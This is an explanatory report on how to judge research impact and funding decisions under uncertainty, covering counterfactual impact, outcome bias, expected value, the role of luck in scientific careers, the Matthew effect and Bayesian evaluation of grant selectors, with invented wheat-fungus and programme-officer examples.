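# Judging the impact of research under uncertainty: luck, selection and credit in stories of success

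## What it means to say that research was worthwhile

Research impact assessment means working out what difference a piece of research has made to people outside the group that did it, such as patients, farmers, lawmakers or the public at large. Governments and charities use it to account for the money they spend on science, and universities use it to argue for more funding. The success story, common in prize citations and funders' annual reports, is an older and less formal approach, in which the writer starts from a known discovery and works backwards to the people who made it. Both approaches are difficult because results depend partly on chance, failed projects leave little record, and another team might have made the same discovery a year or two later.

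Suppose two teams each ask the same funder for $3 million to find a treatment for a fungus that attacks wheat. One plans to screen soil bacteria for a compound that kills the fungus, and the other plans to screen plant extracts. Reviewers who know the field give each team about one chance in ten of success, and nobody has a good reason to prefer either. The funder pays for both. Four years later, the bacteria team has a compound that works, and farmers who spray it save $10 million a year in lost harvests. The plant team has found nothing and has published one short paper reporting that result. A magazine then runs a long article about the bacteria team that dwells on its leader's stubbornness and her instinct for soil. The plant team's leader was just as stubborn, but nobody writes about that team.

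A reader who finishes the article thinking that the research was worthwhile has answered three separate questions at once:

- Did the benefit occur?
- Would it have occurred anyway, without this team?
- Was the project a good choice, given what the team and the funder knew, or could have found out, when they made it?

The answers can differ. Suppose farmers use the compound for twenty years, until a resistant variety of wheat makes it unnecessary. An economist with good farm records could estimate the benefit at $200 million. But suppose a chemical company was screening the same bacteria and would have started selling the compound two years later. The team's work then made the compound available two years sooner, which is worth $20 million, and farmers would have had the other $180 million anyway. The smaller figure is the team's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened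 and what would have happened without its work. This is much harder to estimate in real cases. Neither figure shows whether the funder chose well, because the funder's equally reasonable decision to back the plant team produced nothing.

Official assessments do not always ask all three questions. For the UK's Research Excellence Framework, which grades university research, universities submit case studies of their work's impact. The guidance for the next round, REF 2029 (2025), requires that the impact occurred between August 2020 and July 2028 and that the research "underpinned" it, meaning that without the research the impact would not have occurred or would have been significantly smaller. These requirements cover the benefit and, at least in principle, the counterfactual, but not the quality of the original choice. Universities pick their strongest cases and need not submit representative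 ones. The organisers have also dropped a rule that the research behind a case must reach a set quality grade, reasoning that excellent impact can come from research below it. This is a reasonable way to reward benefits, but it would not show how well a department picks its projects, since the plant team would have no case to submit.

### Outputs, outcomes, impact and proxies

Evaluators divide a project's results into stages. An output is what the project itself produces, such as a paper, a dataset or, for the bacteria team, a compound. An outcome is an effect of the output, such as farmers starting to spray the compound. Impact is the difference the research makes to something people care about, which here is the saved wheat, as distinct from papers, citations or fame.

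These stages are not sharply separated. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results Based Management* (2002), written for foreign-aid programmes, defines outcomes as the "likely or achieved" short-term and medium-term effects of outputs, so an evaluator who follows it can count an effect that has not happened yet. REF 2029, by contrast, rules out anticipated impact. The line between outcome and impact is largely a matter of judgement, according to INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024), a guide for people who evaluate aid projects, and colleagues can read the terms differently even where their organisation has defined them clearly. *Outcomes and Impacts of Development Interventions* compares definitions and identifies 16 distinct defining elements. It therefore helps to ask which stage someone means when they claim that a project "had impact". For example, a theorem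 cited by a thousand mathematicians has no impact in the REF sense, because the REF grades effects on academic knowledge separately.

Decision analysts, who study how people choose under uncertainty, use "outcome" more loosely to mean whatever follows a decision, good or bad. Both uses are standard, and context usually makes clear which one a writer means.

Impact often comes late and is hard to measure, so evaluators often use a proxy, which is something they can measure in its place, such as citations or adoption. RAND, the American research institute, describes the size and number of grants and the number of publications as "surrogate measures" of research quality. There is some justification for using them, because peer reviewers have approved the grants and publications. They are also available early, whereas effects on a community's health may take many years to appear. However, a proxy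 may not match the impact. For example, the bacteria team's paper could be cited five hundred times before any farmer bought the compound.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

None of these terms describes the funder's choice. A useful word for it is "bet", meaning a research effort seen as a choice with several possible outcomes, each with a probability and a value. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes the psychologist Ward Edwards, who held that every real decision is a bet and that its evaluation "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Judging a bet ex ante means judging it by what people knew, or could have known, when they made the choice. Judging it ex post means judging it with knowledge of the results. The two wheat projects deserve the same mark ex ante, although ex post one is a triumph and the other cost $3 million and produced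 a short paper.

*Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column for statisticians in Amstat News, uses a two-by-two table to classify decisions by their quality and the quality of their outcomes. The labels below come from the column, and the research examples are invented.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Good decision** | "Deserved win": small studies favour a drug, and a hospital runs a trial large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting the expected effect. The trial detects it and doctors adopt the drug. | "Bad beat": the hospital runs the same trial of the same drug, the result falls in the unlucky 10%, and the manufacturer abandons a drug that works. |
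| **Bad decision** | "Dumb luck": a clinic tries twenty compounds on six patients each, with no comparison group, and promotes whichever looks best. That compound happens to work. | "Just deserts": the clinic does exactly the same, the best-looking compound is useless, and other doctors spend two years finding that out. |

Each row holds the decision fixed, so the difference between its two cells is luck. People instinctively judge by column instead, which makes the hospital and the clinic look equally clever when things go well. Amstat News singles out dumb luck as the most damaging cell, because the rewards arrive before anyone notices that the process was flawed. The lucky clinic, for example, may well get a larger grant to repeat the same work.

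How far should an evaluator go in ignoring results? The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) cites management scholars who call outcomes "irrelevant as a measure of decision quality". Baron and Hershey are more careful. They agree that information which arrives after a decision has no bearing on how good the decision was. But a judge who cannot see what the decision maker knew may reasonably treat a bad result as a clue to it. That seems right, and it matters for research, where outsiders rarely get to read the original proposal or the reviewers' comments on it. (Letting the result count for more than such a clue is worth is outcome bias.)

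Judging a decision ex ante still holds people responsible for failing to look for information. Suppose the chemical company had already filed a patent application on its bacteria. A funder who never searched the patent records made a worse decision than one who searched carefully and missed it, even if both funded the same project. The checklist in *Defining Decision Quality* includes gathering the relevant information and generating a good set of alternatives, and an evaluator can check both without knowing the outcome. The National Academies add adaptivity, a readiness to change course when new information arrives. This fits research well because a four-year project involves a series of decisions under uncertainty. It may have been sensible to start the project but not to continue it after a hopeless second year.

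### Expected value and hits

The National Academies also borrow a poker rule that the correct decision is the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51%. The rule works when every win is worth the same. But the value of success differs enormously between research projects, so one that will probably fail can still be the better choice.

The standard way to compare such bets is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A project that has a 2% chance of a benefit worth 100, and otherwise yields nothing, has an expected value of 2, while a project that is certain to yield a benefit worth 1 has an expected value of 1.

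Long shot: 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 0 = 2

Safe project: 1.00 × 1 = 1

If the two projects cost the same, the long shot is worth twice as much in expectation, even though it fails 49 times out of 50. Spreading the money over many such projects reduces the role of luck only slowly. A funder who makes 50 independent bets of this kind has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) that all of them fail, and with 100 bets the chance is still about 13%.

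Some funders explicitly reason this way. *Hits-Based Giving* describes the approach of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The funder would regard two $1 million grants as equally promising if one were certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. In practice its staff lean somewhat towards caution, because they suspect that their models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. Such optimism matters in the sum above, where the long shot loses its whole advantage if its true chance of success is 1% and not 2%. I doubt that many reviewers can tell those two probabilities apart.

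The expected value of a project also depends on what other people are doing. Considered alone, the bacteria project had a 10% chance of producing $200 million, an expected value of $20 million for a cost of $3 million. If the chemical company was sure to reach the same result two years later, the project had a 10% chance of adding only $20 million, an expected value of $2 million, which is less than it cost. Whether the funder chose well therefore depends on whether it could have known about the company.

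A hit is a rare outcome large enough to account for much of a portfolio's total value. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when a few extreme cases make up much of the total. Human height is not heavy-tailed, since the tallest of a hundred adults contributes little more than 1% of their combined height. But suppose that of a hundred research projects, 60 yield nothing, 39 yield a benefit of 1 each, and one yields 200. The single hit supplies 84% of the total benefit, and a funder who happened to reject that project would have a total of 39 instead of 239.

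To interpret a hit, an evaluator needs the denominator, which is the full set of comparable attempts, including failures. One hit in ten attempts would justify a very different policy from one in ten thousand. When Open Philanthropy first made the case for hits-based giving in 2016, it cited the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped to start the Green Revolution in crop yields, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill. Either might make up for a great many failures. In a footnote, Open Philanthropy acknowledged the question of how many failed projects lay behind each success, and responded that the examples did not come from a huge pool of possibilities. That helps a little, but it doesn't tell an evaluator how many attempts there were.

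### Who or what is under judgement, and why

A judgement may be about a project, a person, a funder or a method of choosing projects, and evidence about one is not automatically evidence about another. In 2017 Coefficient Giving made the first of several large grants to the biochemist David Baker's laboratory, which was applying machine learning to protein design. The laboratory's tools are now widely used, and Baker won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. This is strong evidence that the project produced something valuable. It is weaker evidence that the funder is good at spotting talent, since Baker was already a leader in his field, although the funder reports that he had struggled to attract sustained support elsewhere for his machine-learning plans. It is weaker still as evidence for hits-based giving in general, because that method must be judged on every grant made under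 it, and Coefficient Giving acknowledges that many of its science projects finished without materially advancing their fields.

The same caution applies to official grades. REF 2029 directs its panels to assess the impact of a university unit's research, not of individuals, so a professor who cites a top-rated case study as proof of personal merit is misreading the grade.

The money has already been spent by the time anyone can look back at research, so looking back has to serve some further purpose. *ISRIA statement* (Adam, Ovseiko and colleagues, 2018), a set of guidelines from an international training school, lists four: advocacy (making the case for research), accountability (showing what the public got for its money), analysis (learning what works) and allocation (deciding who should get funds next). Several of these involve giving credit. In medical research, accountability is the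 most common aim, according to the literature review in *Measuring research impact in Australia’s medical research institutes*.

These purposes call for different evidence. Someone giving credit needs to know whether the benefit occurred and whether it would have come anyway. Someone trying to learn how to choose projects needs the reasoning behind each choice, including the choices that failed. Someone allocating money needs a forecast, and past success helps only to the extent that it came from something that will recur, such as skill or a sound method. RAND therefore advises evaluators to let the purpose of an evaluation determine its design. Problems arise when evidence gathered for one purpose is used for another. A collection of success stories may work well for persuading a finance ministry that research pays. A funder who used the same collection to pick the next round of grants might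 look for stubborn leaders with an instinct for soil, and would have no way of knowing how many such leaders had found nothing.

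## How much of success in research is luck

A funder can tell little from a single compound about whether the bacteria team's leader would succeed again. But a scientist who publishes for thirty years makes many attempts, and if the same people repeatedly do well, luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Researchers have used this idea to estimate how much of success stays with a person and how much changes from one piece of work to the next. They count citations, downloads and grant money, which databases record for huge numbers of people. No such database exists for saved harvests, so the estimates below all concern luck in these proxies, and luck in the benefit itself could be larger or smaller.

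### A fixed factor and a random one

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), and much later work starts from their model. Each physicist had published in the Physical Review journals for at least twenty years, with at least ten papers in all and at least one every five years. The researchers counted the citations each paper received from the same journals within ten years of publication. They call this count the paper's impact, but in this report's terms it is a proxy for impact.

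A physicist's most-cited paper usually appears in the first two decades of a career. To test whether this is because physicists do their best work young, researchers shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's own papers and kept the publication dates fixed. The shuffled careers showed the same pattern, so the timing depends only on how many papers physicists write at each age. The most-cited paper was equally likely to be a physicist's first, last or any in between, which the researchers call the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first published paper, while John Fenn published his prize-winning work after Yale had forced him to retire.

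The rule implies that physicists do not, on average, get better at producing hits with practice, but not that each hit was an accident. A physicist who met one great problem in her life and recognised it at once would fit the rule, as long as such problems turn up at random times.

How much do the physicists themselves differ? The simplest possible model has every paper draw its citations from one common pool, whoever wrote it, so that scientists differ only in how many papers they write. This fails, because physicists who write similar numbers of papers have very different citation records. Sinatra and colleagues therefore gave each scientist a personal multiplier:

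citations after ten years = Q × p

Q is fixed for each scientist. The other factor, p, is drawn at random for each paper, with the same odds for every scientist. The researchers interpret p as the potential of the project a scientist happens to pick, and Q as how well she uses that potential.

Suppose Anna has a Q of 1.2 and Ruth has a Q of 10. The table shows how many citations each would get from the same draws of p under the fitted model.

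| Draw | Anna (Q = 1.2) | Ruth (Q = 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor, in the bottom 5% (p = 0.5) | 0.6 | 5 |
| Typical (p = 2.5) | 3 | 25 |
| About the best of 100 (p = 25) | 30 | 250 |

Even Ruth writes an obscure paper when she happens to get a poor project. Anna needs about a hundred papers to get one with 30 citations. Sinatra and colleagues calculate that if both doubled their output to two hundred papers, Anna's most cited paper would gain only seven citations, while Ruth's would gain more than fifty.

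Anna and Ruth are far apart, however. In the fitted model only about one physicist in 700 has a Q as high as Ruth's. Logarithms make it easier to compare ordinary physicists, because they turn the product into a sum:

log citations = log Q + log p

Since Q and p are uncorrelated, the variances of log Q and log p add up too. Sinatra and colleagues estimate them at 0.21 and 0.93, so the random factor p accounts for 0.93 / 1.14, or about 82%, of the variation between papers. One standard deviation of luck multiplies a paper's citations by about 2.6, and one standard deviation of Q by about 1.6.

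These figures imply that a single paper by a physicist one standard deviation above the average would be cited more than a single paper by an average physicist only about 63% of the time. If each wrote twenty papers, the better physicist would have the higher average log citations about 93% of the time. The personal factor therefore dominates over long careers, even though luck can dominate individual papers. Q also seems to be stable. The researchers estimated it separately from the first and second halves of 823 physicists' papers, and for 95% of the physicists the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce.

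The 82% may include more than luck, because p is a residual. It covers everything that differs between two papers by the same author, including things the author controls. For example, a physicist might spend three years on one paper and two weeks on another, knowing which would matter more, and the difference would still count as luck in the model. The sample also includes only people who lasted twenty years in physics, as Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge.

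### Luck's share depends on who is being compared

Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, applied the same model to 28 kinds of career in science, film, music and books. They measured success by the number of website ratings for films and books, plays for songs, and, again, citations after ten years for papers. They calculated a randomness index, which is the variance of log p divided by the total variance of log success. The index ranges from 0, if luck makes no difference, to 1, if luck explains everything.

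In all 28 fields the random factor varied more than the personal one, so the index was always above one half. It was lowest for classical music and hip-hop, at 0.507. Within science it ranged from 0.517 for theoretical computer science to 0.555 for space science and astronomy, with engineering at 0.523 and political science at 0.546. Janosov and colleagues suggest reasons for some of the differences, such as the long training that classical musicians need. But the differences are only a few hundredths, too small to support much of an explanation for why success in astronomy would depend more on luck than success in engineering.

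These figures are also well below the 82% for the physicists. Part of the gap may come from who was in the two studies. Janosov and colleagues used the records of about 1.2 million scientists, while the 2,887 physicists had already survived two decades of competition for jobs. If that competition removed many people with a low Q, those who remained would be more alike, and luck would explain more of the differences in their success. If everyone had the same Q, luck would explain all of the differences, as it does for the two wheat teams, which had identical prospects but different results.

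How much of success in research is luck depends on who is being compared. Personal differences would probably account for a good deal of success among everyone who ever tried to do science, but for much less among the finalists for a prestigious grant, who have all passed the same filters.

### Why Q need not mean ability

Q measures whatever persists from one of a scientist's papers to the next, which need not be talent. A scientist at a famous university, whose colleagues read her papers first and cite them out of habit, would have a high Q even if her work were ordinary. Sinatra and colleagues write that they do not know how far Q depends on education, institution, gender or the size of the research community, and that the mathematics would be the same if it depended on such things.

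Treating Q as a measure of talent can give odd results in the film data. Christopher Nolan has a Q of about 1,719, the highest of any director, while Michael Curtiz, who directed *Casablanca*, has a Q of 4.8. Janosov and colleagues describe *Casablanca* as a lucky draw because none of Curtiz's other films was a hit on the same scale. But they measure success by the number of ratings on IMDb, a website that opened decades after Curtiz died in 1962, so his low score may mostly reflect which old films people still watch.

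Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, went further and produced a persistent personal factor in a simulation with no differences in talent. A thousand identical scientists each publish 25 papers, which are cited at random in the first round. In every later round, authors copy citations from the round before, with a probability proportional to the logarithm of the cited scientist's total citations. One citation in ten goes to a random paper by the same scientist, to represent self-citation. The simulation runs for twenty rounds of six months each.

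In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If each paper's luck were independent, the chance of this would be about 0.2%. Small chance differences in the first round had grown into lasting reputations, and fitting the Q-model to the results would have given some scientists a high Q.

The assumption that authors copy citations is plausible. When several papers cite a source with the same misprint, their authors probably copied the reference from one another, and earlier work on such misprints suggested that about 80% of citations are copies. However, all the simulated papers appear at the same moment, so the model cannot test whether a persistent reputation would stay as stable over decades as Q does. Simkin also accepts that citing is not entirely random, since 6 of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize in mathematics were among the top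 1% of mathematicians by citations. The simulation is still a good reason not to treat a consistent record as proof of talent.

One way to settle the matter would be to compare Q with some outside measure of quality. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, tried this with Nobel Prizes, using numbers reconstructed from published graphs. The physics sample contained about 25 laureates, and 5 of them were among the 25 physicists with the highest Q. This is a correlation of only 0.19, which Simkin takes as a sign that Q has little to do with quality. That seems too harsh, because 25 physicists picked at random would include only about 0.2 laureates on average. A high Q greatly raises the odds of a Nobel Prize, even though most people with a high Q never win one. (Prize committees may also notice work because others cite it, so the comparison is not fully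 independent.)

Simkin's evidence on books is harder to reconcile with the view that Q reflects talent. On the book website Goodreads, a book's number of ratings is almost uncorrelated with its average rating (0.022). Average ratings are a poor measure of quality because readers mostly choose books they expect to like, but popularity does not look like a good measure either. Simkin concludes that any ability behind a high Q is closer to marketing.

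In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tried to separate lasting differences between programmers from advantages that fade. They studied people who write packages, which are pieces of software that other programmers can build on, using public records from the code-sharing site GitHub for 2015 to 2025. In their main analysis, they measured a contribution's success by how many other packages depended on it five years later, directly or through one intermediary. They explored half of the data first and then repeated the analysis on the other half.

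The timing of a programmer's biggest hit was again close to random. On a scale where 1 is the last work of a career, the average position was 0.548, compared with 0.562 expected by chance. The slight tendency towards early works was stronger in longer careers. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that early works may have benefited from extra attention or from entering a less crowded field.

To divide up the persistence, they measured how strongly the success of one work predicts the success of another by the same person, and how this changes with the distance between the two. A permanent difference between people should keep even distant works correlated. If one success merely gives the next a temporary boost, the correlation should fade as the works get further apart. They therefore fitted the curve

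r(k) = A + Bρ^k

where r(k) is the correlation between works k places apart, A is the permanent part and Bρ^k is the part that fades. A came out at about 0.25, so a stable personal factor explained about a quarter of the variation in success. It made up only about 19% of the persistence, and fading momentum made up the rest.

The second figure is uncertain because the stable share of persistence was 18%, 35% or 100%, depending on which half of the data Ibrahim and Zaki used and how they handled a gap in the records from 2020 to 2022. They call this division less settled than their other results. They call the stable part "positional advantage" because it could come from position as well as skill. Other research has found that GitHub users accept code at different rates depending on the author's apparent gender and country.

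To test whether AI coding tools had changed the pattern, they also compared the same programmers before and after January 2023. The stable factor's share of the variation rose, but by about as much as it had for an earlier group who had only grown older. The difference between the two increases was +0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to +0.23. That rules out a very large change, but a comparison of only 421 programmers could easily miss a moderate one.

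### How early luck compounds

This kind of momentum is called cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect, a term the sociologist Robert Merton introduced in 1968. People who are already successful get a disproportionate share of further success, so a little early luck can grow into a large and lasting difference.

In a simple model, luck alone can give two equally good papers very different citation counts. Suppose that each paper starts with one citation, and that each new citation goes to one of them with a probability equal to its share of the citations so far. Whichever paper gets the first new citation then has two out of three, so it is twice as likely as the other to get the next. After 100 new citations, every possible split between the two papers is equally likely, from 100–0 to 0–100. About half the time, one paper gets at least three quarters of them. If authors instead chose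 which paper to cite by tossing a coin, a split that uneven would happen less than once in a million times. Someone who saw only the final counts would naturally conclude that one paper was much better.

It is hard to check this against real careers, because each career happens only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), avoided this problem by running the same market several times. They set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", which all started with zero downloads, and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded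 each song.

In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose alone. Which songs became hits also differed from world to world. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, where the website listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid. Since the songs were the same and the participants were assigned at random, even someone who knew everything about the music could not have predicted the exact result in any one world.

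Quality still mattered. Salganik and colleagues measured it by a song's popularity among the people who chose alone. They found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between. A follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed people the songs' true popularity inverted. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

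Research funding offers something close to such an experiment, because the applicants just above and just below a funder's cutoff are very similar. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) uses review scores and decisions from a large Dutch programme to compare applicants who had just won a grant with those who had just missed one. The two groups had almost identical scores, so which group an applicant ended up in was largely luck.

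Chemistry World's *Award success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade* reports that the narrow winners collected more than twice as much funding as the narrow losers over the next eight years. They were also 1.5 times as likely to have become full professors. The funding gap had two causes. Reviewers in later competitions rated the earlier winners more highly, and 60% of the winners entered those competitions, compared with 40% of the losers. If everyone who entered had the same chance of success, the difference in entry alone would give the winners 1.5 times as many later grants.

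*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reasonably points out that some Matthew effect is to be expected, because researchers differ in quality and funders should reward the better ones. Differences in quality may explain why money is concentrated across a whole field, but they cannot explain a gap between two groups with the same scores. The Dutch comparison, however, covers only applicants near the funding line in one programme. It does not show how much a grant matters to applicants rated far above or below that line, and the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

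Early funding may lead to more funding without improving the research. In *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, Stavropoulou and Viney (2026) followed 814 finalists for early-career awards from the UK's Medical Research Council, about half of whom had won. They weighted the two groups to match in age, earlier publications, earlier funding and other recorded characteristics. Winners later received much more research income, but overall the study detected no difference in how much the two groups published or how often they were cited. Among women, however, winners were cited more than losers. The study may somewhat overstate the income gap because it left out 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won an early-career award from another funder, and these were probably among the stronger losers.

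A funder that looked only at income would see the winners' later grants as confirmation that it had chosen well. Neither study measured whether the work benefited patients or anyone else, and luck could play a different part there. The bacteria team's compound had to be safe, cheap to make and attractive to farmers, and it could have failed on any of these for reasons outside the team's control. But reputation affects sales less than it affects citations, because farmers will soon stop buying a spray that doesn't kill the fungus on their wheat.

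## What one success or failure reveals about the quality of a bet

Even when luck has a large share in results, each result carries some information about the choice behind it. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount. A judge starts with the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by a ratio, which compares how probable the result would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false:

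new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if true / probability if false)

Suppose a funding agency employs two kinds of programme officer. A good selector's projects become hits 4% of the time, and a poor selector's 2% of the time. One officer, Maria, is equally likely to be either, so the odds that she is good start at 1 to 1. If her first project is a hit, the odds double to 2 to 1, because a good selector is twice as likely to produce one, and the probability that she is good rises from 50% to 67%. If the project fails, the odds become 96 to 98, and the probability falls only to 49.5%. A failure is weak evidence because nearly all of a good selector's projects fail too, so it would take 34 failures to cancel out one hit.

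| Maria's record | Probability that she is a good selector |
| --- | --- |
| 1 project, a failure | 49.5% |
| 1 project, a hit | 67% |
| 10 projects, 1 hit | 62% |
| 50 projects, no hits | 26% |
| 50 projects, 1 hit | 42% |
| 50 projects, 2 hits | 60% |

A profile of Maria that described only her one hit would read the same whether she had backed one project or fifty. But if she backed fifty and only one succeeded, she is more likely to be a poor selector than a good one.

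These figures depend on the starting odds. If only one officer in ten were good, a single hit would raise the probability that Maria is good to just 18%. The imbalance between hits and failures applies only to long shots. Suppose the agency funded routine projects, which succeed 95% of the time under a good selector and 50% of the time under a poor one. One success would then raise the probability from 50% to 66%, and one failure would cut it to 9%.

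Even the jump to 67% matters less than it seems for predicting how Maria's next project will do. Before her first hit, any project of hers had a 3% chance of success, halfway between the two rates. After the hit, the chance is 3.3%.

### How many projects it takes

The agency might instead compare the hit rates of two officers directly, without assuming in advance what the rates are. Statisticians usually design such a comparison to have a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the true rates are 4% and 2%, the number of projects needed from each officer is

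n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. At twenty projects a year, each officer would need 57 years to complete enough projects. The agency could decide sooner if it somehow knew that every officer's rate was either 4% or 2%. An officer with 15 hits in 370 projects would then have about a 96% chance of having the 4% rate, but 370 projects would still take more than eighteen years.

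This calculation treats all hits as equally valuable. If instead nine hits in ten are worth 10 and the tenth is worth 1,000, the good selector's average project is still worth twice as much as the poor selector's (4.36 against 2.18). But 92% of the value comes from the hits worth 1,000, which make up only 0.4% of the good selector's projects and 0.2% of the poor selector's. Comparing the two averages with the same reliability would take about 9,900 projects each. The agency would need fewer projects if it only counted hits, but it would then ignore the differences in value that matter most.

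Real payoffs can be at least this uneven. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5% of companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of the total market value. A random sample of 100 of these companies would have about a 61% chance of including none of the top 0.5%. If it included none, its average value would typically be about a third of the true average, or less. In the most extreme heavy-tailed distributions, the variance is infinite, so the formula above gives no sample size.

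### Regression toward the mean

An unusually good result tends to come from both merit and good luck. Only the merit reliably carries over to the next attempt, so the next result is likely to be closer to average. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean.

In the model that Sinatra and colleagues fitted to physicists' careers, the lasting personal factor accounts for only about 18% of the variation in log citations between papers. If a physicist writes a paper with 8.5 times the typical number of citations, it is two standard deviations above average on the log scale. Even if her ability and effort stay the same, her next paper should be only about 0.37 standard deviations above average, or about 1.5 times the typical number.

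The same thing happens in reverse after a bad result. If a funder gave prizes to the teams with the best results and advice to the teams with the worst, the prize winners would probably do less well next time and the advised teams better, even if neither the prizes nor the advice had any effect. The funder might easily conclude that advice works and prizes do harm.

### When the top performers are not the best

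Regression toward the mean does not by itself change the ranking. The person with the best record may be less exceptional than she looks but could still be the best guess for who is most able. However, Denrell and Liu (2012) showed in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that under some conditions the highest performers are on average less able than people just below them.

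In one model, players go through a series of rounds, and success in one round makes success in later rounds more likely. The Independent's *Coming second place means you win in the end, according to scientist* describes a simulation with fifty rounds and five million players, in which the top finishers were about five percentage points less skilled than players further down.

In a simpler example, Ines and Tom each play a game of fifty rounds. Ines is skilled and has an 80% chance of winning each round, whatever happened in the round before. Tom has an even chance of winning his first round, but each win gives him a 97.5% chance of winning the next. Ines will win all fifty rounds about once in 70,000 attempts, while Tom will do it about once in seven. A perfect record is therefore strong evidence that the player is someone like Tom, whereas forty wins is typical for Ines.

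According to Denrell and Liu, the condition is whether skill could produce the extreme performance or luck is required. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) uses a model that makes this easy to calculate. Each firm's performance is the sum of its skill, which is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and its luck. The table applies Bayes' rule to the model, first with luck that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and then with luck that follows a heavy-tailed one (Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom).

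| Observed performance | Chance of high skill, normal luck | Chance of high skill, heavy-tailed luck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 82% | 71% |
| 5 | 99% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50.5% |

To score 10, a skilled firm needs luck of 9 and an unskilled firm needs luck of 10. If luck follows a bell curve, luck of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as luck of 10, so the firm is almost certainly skilled. If luck has heavy tails, the two are almost equally likely. Then a firm that scores 100 must have been extraordinarily lucky whether or not it is skilled, so its score is almost no evidence of skill, and a firm that scores 2 is a better one to imitate.

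Denrell and colleagues also simulated what happens when the worst-performing tenth of firms drop out in each period and new firms replace them. When each firm kept the luck it had drawn on entry and that luck was heavy-tailed, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back almost to 50%, so firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than those that had survived 20. When firms drew new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms rose steadily, even with heavy tails, because a firm could not survive for long on one lucky draw.

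In the physicists' model, the personal factor multiplies luck instead of adding to it, and the logarithm of luck follows a bell curve. Scientists with more citations then always have a higher personal factor on average, even at the very top, so heavy tails alone are no reason to doubt the most successful scientists. It becomes more plausible that a higher citation count goes with a lower personal factor if some scientists benefit much more than others from early success, as Tom does.

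There is some evidence of a similar pattern in pay. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a study that linked Swedish men's scores on a military entrance test to their later earnings. Average scores rose with earnings up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off and dipped slightly at the very top. This fits the theory, although the test did not measure motivation, creativity or social skills, any of which might matter more at the top.

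Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting a big hit can be a sign of poor judgement. Suppose one reviewer predicts success for a random half of all projects. A more careful reviewer predicts it for only 4% of projects, and these include 30% of the hits. The careless reviewer is more likely to have predicted any given hit (50% against 30%), but someone who also counted false predictions would rank the careful reviewer higher.

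### A test from poker

*Playing in the dark*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this scepticism to efforts to make AI go well. It compares such work to poker, where a strong professional's edge over a competent player is about 5% of the money wagered. According to the essay, luck far outweighs skill over fewer than roughly 100,000 hands. Shaping history is harder still, because humanity will live through the emergence of powerful AI only once. The essay concludes that "apparent success is weak evidence of skill", that apparent failure is weak evidence of its absence, and that the field should spread its effort over many different bets.

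The essay gives no source for its poker figures, but there is good data on how quickly skill shows. *Beyond Chance* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015) analysed a year of online games, with 456 million observations, each of one player in one hand. The researchers took the best and worst performers from the first six months and compared their results on randomly drawn hands from the next six. With samples of about 1,500 hands or more, the earlier winners came out ahead more than 75% of the time. The researchers chose the 75% threshold because it is the rate expected if skill decides half of the contests and a coin toss decides the rest.

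The two figures could both be right, since the essay compares a professional with a competent player, and *Beyond Chance* compares the best with the worst. The number of hands needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap in ability, so halving the gap quadruples the number. If both figures used the same standard of proof, they would agree if the gap in the essay's comparison were about an eighth of the gap in *Beyond Chance*. Most funding decisions are probably closer to the essay's comparison, because finalists for a grant tend to be close in ability.

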